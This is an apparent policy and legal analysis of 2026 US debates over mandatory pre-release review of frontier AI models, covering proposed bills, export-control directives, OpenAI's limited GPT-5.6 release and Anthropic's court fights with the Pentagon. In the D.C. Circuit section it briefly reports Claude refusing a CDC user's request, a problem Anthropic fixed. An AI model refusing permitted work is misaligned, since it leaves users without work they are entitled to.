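Two days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the government to have the power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency laws had been the right approach in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had since shown that the risks were real, and he wanted rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, which require an aircraft to pass technical tests before it carries passengers.

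Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

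Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic was less sure how the blocking power should work and offered a menu of options. The strictest limits on the agency would be:

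- it could not restrict a model on the strength of its own view of the risk, but only if the developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, the evaluation was inadequate, or the evaluation or the developer's own risk assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe;
- it would have to sue for the restriction, with temporary orders allowed in emergencies;
- it would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could get a fast court ruling.

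These limits address the worry about favouritism well, but they depend heavily on independent evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of them does not yet exist.

OpenAI also wants mandatory rules. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass national requirements before it adjourned. He wanted the requirements to depend on a model's capabilities and to apply only to the handful of companies building the most capable systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that OpenAI's proposals included mandatory pre-deployment tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

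Lehane did not say who would stop a model that failed. OpenAI's June proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the plan with Anthropic's, notes that OpenAI's outside evaluator could not block a release.

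CAISI still has no statute of its own. In 2024, House and Senate committees approved bills to give one to its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, but neither became law.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills take different approaches to a review power. In the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the NSA early access to models, as the law firm King & Spalding explained in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). In the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely mostly on licensed private inspectors and give the commerce secretary an emergency power.

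| | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Secure AI Act (S. 5061) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Jay Obernolte (Republican) |
| Trigger | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Strong performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security, the economy, health or safety | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; outside inspection only for the largest developers |
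| Who reviews | Energy Department | NSA, for models identified with tests from a NIST-based board | Inspectors licensed by Commerce |
| Deadline | None for finishing the tests | Access at least 21 days before release | An inspection report at least every six months |
| Power to stop a model | Only if the developer doesn't take part | None | Yes, for "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
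| Last known step | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 | Introduced July 2026 | Text dated 22 July 2026 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is tougher on developers that refuse to take part than on dangerous models. A company would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model if it refused. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did terribly in the tests. The bill's purpose is largely to collect evidence. The Energy Department would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill because it would make the government more aware of a fast-changing technology.

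Warner's bill comes closest to a mandatory version of Trump's framework. The NSA would receive everything needed to run the model and then send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding noted that the bill does not cover what happens if the NSA hasn't finished after 21 days, or if the developer disputes the results. The bill would also create a public register of frontier models, which would answer one of Protect Democracy's questions.

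The FRONTIER Act would not require the government to test models before release. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire an inspector licensed by the Commerce Department. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who alone could order the company to stop.

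Obernolte had already released a longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with Representative Lori Trahan on 4 June. FGS Global (2026) described it as 269 pages long and called a three-year block on state AI laws its most consequential provision. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws, but only those on AI developers' disclosure, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. Anthropic would accept preemption of state laws only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal.

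None of the three bills is known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. LegisLetter's tracker page for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, *S. 2938*, showed no action in the nine months after the bill's introduction. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's package was unlikely to pass unchanged before the session ended. Measures that can't pass alone sometimes pass as part of the annual defence policy bill, the route the House has chosen for the ten-year renewal of CISA 2015.

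### What the European Union and Illinois chose

The European Union can already order companies to withdraw AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. A developer whose model poses such a risk must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to restrict or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which the EU's Court of Justice can review.

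Even the EU does not require approval before release, so Amodei's proposal goes further than European law on this point. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, but it does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

Illinois relies on outside audits instead, under Senate Bill 315, which both Anthropic and OpenAI supported. Auditors can expose a company that breaks its own safety rules, but they can't take a model off the market. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the more ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would probably displace the Illinois audits, because audits are among the subjects the Act reserves for federal law.

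### The choices a statute has to make

Each proposal answers some of the questions that Lutnick's letter left open. None answers all of them equally well.

| Choice | Options in the proposals | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computing power, company size or tested capability | Commerce acted after a report about one model's safeguards |
| Standard of risk | Imminent catastrophe (FRONTIER Act); an evaluation or risk assessment that finds significant catastrophic risk (Anthropic) | Possible use by foreign military intelligence, with no stated threshold |
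| Time limit | 21 days before release (Warner); 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one (FRONTIER Act) | None, until BIS revised or withdrew the requirement |
| Evidence | A written finding and access to the record, or an independent evaluation | By Anthropic's account, only verbal evidence |
| Publication | Final orders and the reasons for lifting an order, with redactions (FRONTIER Act) | A confidential letter, which Bloomberg published |
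| Appeal | A hearing and then a court (FRONTIER Act), or a lawsuit before any restriction (Anthropic) | No hearing, and almost no judicial review |
| Open models | Include them before release, or leave them out | Did not arise; both models were closed |

Developers know how much computing power they use, so a trigger based on it lets them tell in advance whether the law applies. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and Anthropic expects that developers may need less of it over time to build a dangerous model. A capability test like Warner's tracks danger more closely, though a company may not know it is covered until late in development.

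Review before release matters most for open models, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill expressly covers. A FRONTIER Act emergency order could bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with it, but it would do little about copies already downloaded by others. Lehane warned Congress against turning a frontier safety law into a law on open models. He said most open models compete on cost and control. That is a reasonable case for leaving weaker open models alone, but it doesn't justify exempting an open model at the frontier.

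### The June directive under these rules

The Hawley-Blumenthal and Warner bills would have changed little in June. Warner's would have given the NSA access to Fable 5 by 19 May, three weeks before launch, but Anthropic had already let the government test the model. Neither bill provides for recalling a released model if its developer has complied, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that either would limit export controls.

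Under the strictest version of Anthropic's plan, Commerce could not have acted on the jailbreak report alone. The report came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer. Commerce would have needed a finding from a qualified evaluator or from Anthropic's own risk assessment, and would then have had to sue. In an emergency, it would depend on a court granting a temporary order quickly.

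The FRONTIER Act is the best test because Obernolte wrote its emergency section for this kind of case. Lutnick would have had to determine that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model helping with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available".

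Anthropic would have answered that other models could find the same flaws. The bill's wording makes that argument harder, because it excludes information people can get elsewhere only if the source isn't another general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still have argued that help from a rival's public chatbot is "publicly available", and a judge would have had to decide whether that was enough.

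Lutnick would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. Sacks and Anthropic could then hardly have disagreed so completely about what the government had asked for. The order would have had to describe the danger, set a timetable for compliance and state the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days, by 15 June. Instead, House members had to write to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what he had done.

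The timetable would have helped Anthropic much less. If it had requested a hearing the day it received the order, Lutnick would have had until 12 July to decide, and the provisional order could have lasted another week, until 19 July. Without a hearing, it could have lasted until 27 July. The real controls ended on 30 June, before any of these dates. No court could have reviewed the provisional order while it was in force, except on a claim that the emergency section or the secretary's authority under the Act was itself unconstitutional. A claim that Lutnick was punishing Anthropic would probably have had to wait for a final order. That is a serious gap in protection for a company already in litigation with the Pentagon, whose secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June controls.

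A final order would be easier to challenge than the directive was. The federal trial court in Washington could set the order aside as arbitrary, a kind of review that export law rules out. At the hearing before the order, the developer could see all the information the secretary had relied on. The bill makes no exception for classified material, so Congress would probably have to add one or address the problem in some other way.

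The bill would also make its emergency section the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter, however, was based on foreign military intelligence and never mentioned catastrophe, so a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that this provision did not apply. To rule out that argument, Congress would have to mention export controls by name. It is separately considering the scope of those controls in the Remote Access Security Act.

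### The case against licensing

Opponents say that a licence protects the companies that can afford it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plan would lead to accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Fortune (2026) reported similar doubts about OpenAI's motives when it asked California for stricter rules in August. Large companies do have a motive, but the proposals mostly exempt the firms that opponents say they would drive out. A start-up would be far below the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending threshold for outside inspection. The danger is greater for a well-funded challenger that has just passed the threshold, because it would face its first inspection under standards that the established companies had helped to shape.

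Security experts worry more about delay. Krikorian wrote that Firefox's developers fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched only 97. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the June shutdown reckless because it took tools from defenders while attackers could find similar ones elsewhere. This is strong evidence against a sudden shutdown, but weaker evidence against a 21-day review before release, during which trusted partners could already be using the model to fix their software.

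An American licence also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. Krikorian noted that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released capable models for anyone to download around the time of the June ban, though he didn't claim that they matched Mythos. If such models do catch up, a federal review would give defenders time to patch their systems but do little else.

The law might also outlast the risks it was written for. Amodei made this argument himself, writing that under a fixed list of requirements in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, 95% of the effort tends to go to things that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest dangers aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its policy much faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. The seven-year limit in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly addresses this problem, but the bill also makes it worse by requiring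 Congress to pass a joint resolution before the Energy Department can change which models the bill covers.

Another serious objection to the bill is that it could give the government more power than it used in June. The June directive covered exports and foreign nationals. A FRONTIER Act order could also stop Americans from using a model, or stop the developer from training it or using it internally. The emergency power has no delayed start date, but the first outside inspections might not be due until about 18 months after enactment. During that period, the commerce secretary could shut down models without the inspection system meant to inform the decision.

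Some critics think Anthropic encouraged the government to go too far. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the directive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but called the June order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. For anyone worried about politicisation, a statute is an improvement only if its limits hold when the president and the developer are on bad terms.

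For most of Trump's term, the administration has opposed mandatory rules. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House Accord is voluntary, though according to its text some of its steps might later become law.

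King & Spalding reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also discussed a middle course with industry. Leading AI companies proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Federal law generally requires stockbrokers to join that organisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version could start with volunteers, but Congress would have to pass a law before the body could bind a company that refused to join.

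The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

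## Whether developers can refuse a voluntary review

Until Congress passes a law of this kind, federal review of AI models depends on developers' consent, which means little if they can't safely refuse. No company is known to have turned down the framework itself, so the best evidence comes from two earlier disputes. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude and then had to fight a federal blacklisting in two courts. In June OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

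### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June, but only a small group of organisations could use them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that "at their request" it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

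The remaining details come from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which other outlets repeated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, the request for a phased release came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices, ONCD and OSTP. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited release at a Q&A on Wednesday 24 June. According to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*, he followed up on Thursday with a memo in which he reportedly wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He also told staff that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model".

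According to The Information, OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

OpenAI's public statement and Altman's memo differ on whether officials could strike names from the list of partners OpenAI had chosen. If they could, OpenAI needed their permission to serve a customer and was not just keeping them informed. The public statement doesn't rule this out, since a company can share a list and then wait for objections. The memo is probably closer to what happened, because Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with his own employees, but OpenAI has not published it. A White House spokesperson told The Information only that the administration "continues to collaborate with frontier AI labs".

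Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained how they decided who qualified. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. OpenAI promised general release "in the coming weeks", and Altman hoped it would happen a couple of weeks after the preview began, or around 10 July.

Engadget reported OpenAI's plan in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026), under the line "So much for voluntary review." The framework did not exist yet, and even if officials had only asked to approve each customer, their approval would be hard to tell apart from the mandatory preclearance that Executive Order 14409 disclaimed.

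### What a refusal could cost

OpenAI has not said that anyone threatened it, but it knew what the government could do to a developer because the government had already done most of it to Anthropic.

The quickest measure is an export-control letter. Lutnick had signed the June directive against Anthropic 12 days before Altman spoke to his staff, and Fable 5 was still offline when GPT-5.6 launched. Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5, and they raised no objection when it announced the release, according to The Information's report. The directive was therefore not a punishment for refusing a review. Since even a developer that cooperated could lose its product overnight, OpenAI had more to worry about if it ignored a direct request from the government.

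Federal contracts give the government a slower, more ordinary way to influence developers. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency could just as easily refuse to buy a model that government testers hadn't examined, and that would usually be legal.

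The government would have a weaker legal case if it demanded to review every model the company made, including ones it had no plans to buy. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government can't use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it is paying for. But that rule protects constitutional rights, and it is unclear whether a company has a constitutional right to release a model untested.

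A supply-chain-risk designation has wider effects than the loss of a contract, because it can stop a company's other customers from using its products in their own government work. Lawyers for Anthropic said a ban would cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*.

A designation would do little harm to a start-up that has no federal business and no customers who do federal work. But an export-control letter could hurt almost any developer, since most have foreign users and many have foreign engineers.

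### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Under the usage policy for this work, customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

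While discussing a new deployment with Anthropic in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

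Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, according to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat probably referred to the part of the Act that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders.

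Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic "a radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made formal designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

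### Judge Lin's rulings

The larger case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It covered Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252 of title 10, a defence procurement law.

To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government seriously harmed it, and that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in that harm. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* identified two points in Lin's early reasoning that helped Anthropic: AI safety is a matter of important public debate, and the company had made its disagreement public.

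On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the measures while the case continued. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". She said the measures seemed designed to punish Anthropic instead, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

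The government then had to produce the records behind its decision, including the emails between Amodei and Michael. At the hearing on 30 July, Lin seemed unconvinced that the designation was based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. She said the record had "gotten worse for the government", according to a later FedScoop article, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

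Government lawyers also relied on the *Pickering* test, which gives the government more room to act on the speech of its own employees and contractors. According to Lawfare, the judge asked whether the test would apply if the government was trying to stop unfair criticism of the president. The Justice Department's lawyer said that it would, but that the government would still have to prove a legitimate interest.

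Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything on 27 August. She held that *Pickering* did not apply and that Anthropic would have won even if it had. The only justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude once the model was inside a national security system. The government had since dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its one remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's dealings with the press.

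Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened the government's case, because he had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he labelled it a danger. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract after the ban, and had told Anthropic that "we are very close here".

National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that each of Lin's three grounds would have been enough by itself. Besides retaliation, she found that the government had given Anthropic no notice or hearing beforehand, and that the designation broke procurement law. She made the injunction permanent and refused even a short stay. Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

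Her order does not require anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means, and its lawyer said in July that it planned to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth's other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a company can seek review only in the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. However, the judges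 agreed to decide the case quickly.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. The statute covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the developer's motive.

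| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain statute | Section 3252: risk of sabotage by "an adversary" | 2018 Act: risk of manipulation by "any person" |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Violated, because Anthropic had no notice or hearing beforehand | Satisfied by prompt notice and a later chance to respond |
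| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Designation upheld |
| Last known step | Permanent injunction, 27 August | Government opposed rehearing, 18 November |

The statutes' different wording explains part of the split. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority distinguished Lin's reading of section 3252 and did not reject it. But the courts also read the same events differently. Lin treated the two restrictions as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas thought Anthropic could enforce them through training, so that a defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. He also relied on Claude's past refusals of government users' requests. The refusal that government lawyers kept citing to Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which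 was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. Under the majority's approach, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

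On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reported. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Three cases are few to base a prediction on, and appeals courts grant very few of these requests. No decision is known as of early December 2026. Meanwhile, contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work face legal risk and disruption, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*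 (2026) warned.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes it harder for a developer to defend refusing a model review on free-speech grounds, because declining to hand over a model is closer to rejecting a contract term than to criticising the government. The developer would have a stronger speech claim if it explained its refusal publicly and officials then held the explanation against it, as Lin found they had done with Anthropic.

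Under the statute, Hegseth would still have to explain in writing how an untested model created a risk of manipulation in something his department used, and why no milder measure was reasonably available. That would be difficult if the department could simply stop buying the model. He also could not use the 2018 Act to stop the developer from selling to the public.

### When a request becomes coercion

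The Supreme Court has ruled that officials can violate the Constitution by pressuring people to comply, even without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The notices thanked them in advance for their cooperation and said the commission could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but a police officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the list, and the distributor stopped selling the books. Four publishers sued, though the distributor did not, and the Court held that he had not acted voluntarily and that the scheme was unconstitutional.

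*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo. The National Rifle Association said she had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had broken the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not use their power over one party to suppress another's speech. As a guide to telling persuasion from coercion, the Court looked at four things:

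- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official had regulatory authority over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court ruled that two states and five social media users lacked standing to sue over their claim that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. It did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful. The plaintiffs couldn't show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular removals, or that officials were likely to cause them the same harm again. The platforms had been removing similar posts before the government got involved.

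All three cases were about speech, so they would help a developer only if releasing a model is protected expression. Assuming it is, the evidence about GPT-5.6 is mixed.

The officials seem to have used mild language. OpenAI called it a request, and Altman reportedly told staff that the government had "asked". Lutnick's reported warning was firmer, but his exact words aren't public.

Lutnick's position matters more than his tone because he is in charge of export controls and had just used them against OpenAI's main competitor. ONCD and OSTP can't penalise a developer, so OpenAI could have refused a request from them alone with little legal risk.

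It is harder to judge whether OpenAI felt threatened. The company publicly criticised the arrangement on launch day, which it might not have done if it were frightened, but it still complied. Others in the industry were uneasy by then. In the Anthropic case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their employers' rival, and TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the administration's actions threatened the speech rights of the associations' own members.

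Nobody has reported that Lutnick mentioned consequences. Under *Vullo*, a threat need not be explicit, and after 12 June he may not have needed to state one. OpenAI would have a plausible claim of coercion if he made the call as The Information described it, but only a weak claim without the call. OpenAI is not known to have sued, and no court has ruled on the request.

A business left out of the preview could try to sue instead, as the publishers did in 1963. It would have better evidence of causation than the users in *Murthy* had, because OpenAI has said in writing that it limited access at the government's request. The business would still need to show that OpenAI would otherwise have given it access, and that it was likely to be excluded in the same way again.

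### Reasons to agree without pressure

OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. Staged release was already an industry practice, and Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April. OpenAI had spent weeks testing GPT-5.6's safeguards against attack, and had shown the government its plans as part of what it called "ongoing engagement". It may have shared officials' concerns about the model and disagreed only about how long to restrict it.

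Developers can also gain commercially from a review. Government testers have classified knowledge of how hostile states attack computer networks, and a company selling to banks or the military would like to tell them that these testers had examined its model. A review also gives the developer some defense if something later goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress for mandatory testing, which suggests that they don't see testing itself as an imposition.

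The administration's claim that developers consented is fairly strong for model testing. They signed testing agreements in 2024, long before anyone had used export controls against a model. The claim is much weaker for limits on which customers get a model first, since OpenAI told both the public and its staff that it didn't want such limits to become normal.

### Evidence that would settle the question

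The clearest evidence that review is voluntary would be a developer refusing it without being penalized. For example, a company with large federal contracts might decline to submit a model that met the government's threshold, release it on its own schedule, and a year later still have its contracts and have received no export-control letter. That would support the administration's case more than any number of companies agreeing to review, though it would be less convincing if the company's chief executive were a friend of the president.

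Microsoft did not sign the White House Accord, so its case may be a smaller test of whether developers can refuse a voluntary review. But the Accord doesn't ask for access to models, so officials might care less about a refusal to sign it than about a refusal to submit a model for review.

If the government acted against a developer that had refused a review, its motive could be unclear, because the model might really be dangerous. Investigators would need to compare the model with a similar one from a developer that had taken part. Lin used the same kind of comparison when she relied on the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other models.

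Existing records could settle what happened in June, especially notes of Lutnick's call, Altman's full memo, and the emails naming trusted partners, which agencies have withheld. If officials accepted every name OpenAI proposed, "approving" may have meant only that OpenAI told them the names. If they rejected some, OpenAI needed the government's permission to serve those customers, but it would still be unclear what the company thought would happen if it served them anyway. A congressional committee could ask Altman to answer that under oath.

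## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

OpenAI had reason to take Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reported call seriously because he had used export law against its main competitor earlier that month. S&P Global reported that in July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told House members that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. How much developers should fear those tools depends partly on whether Commerce used them lawfully in June.

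The June directive treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export, although the model never leaves the developer's servers. Mayer Brown called it novel both to treat an AI model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export.

### How export controls work

Under the EAR, a company has to answer four questions before it sends something abroad:

1. Is there an item? An item can be a physical good, software or technology, under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021). Technology includes the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another item, such as a blueprint. A service is not an item.
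2. Is the company exporting it? Shipping or transmitting the item out of the country counts, and so do some transfers to foreigners inside the United States.
3. Does the export need a licence? BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and the requirement for a listed item depends on where it is going. Under separate rules, even an unlisted item may need a licence if it is going to a dangerous user, such as a hostile country's military intelligence service.
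4. Will BIS grant the licence? Some rules start from a presumption of denial. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications too.

Most exports need no licence, because most goods, programs and technical information are not on the list and are going to harmless customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on deemed exports, *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), applies when a company gives a foreign person in the United States access to technology or source code (the version of a program that programmers write and read). It expressly excludes object code, the version a computer runs, which people can hardly read. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. A German engineer on a work visa is therefore a foreign person until granted a green card.

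BIS can use an "is informed" letter to require a licence for an export that did not need one before, but the letter can't make an activity an export if it isn't one already. These letters often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", News Times reported. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The letter covered both sending a model out of the country and the "release of the model" to a foreign national, Harvard Law Review noted.

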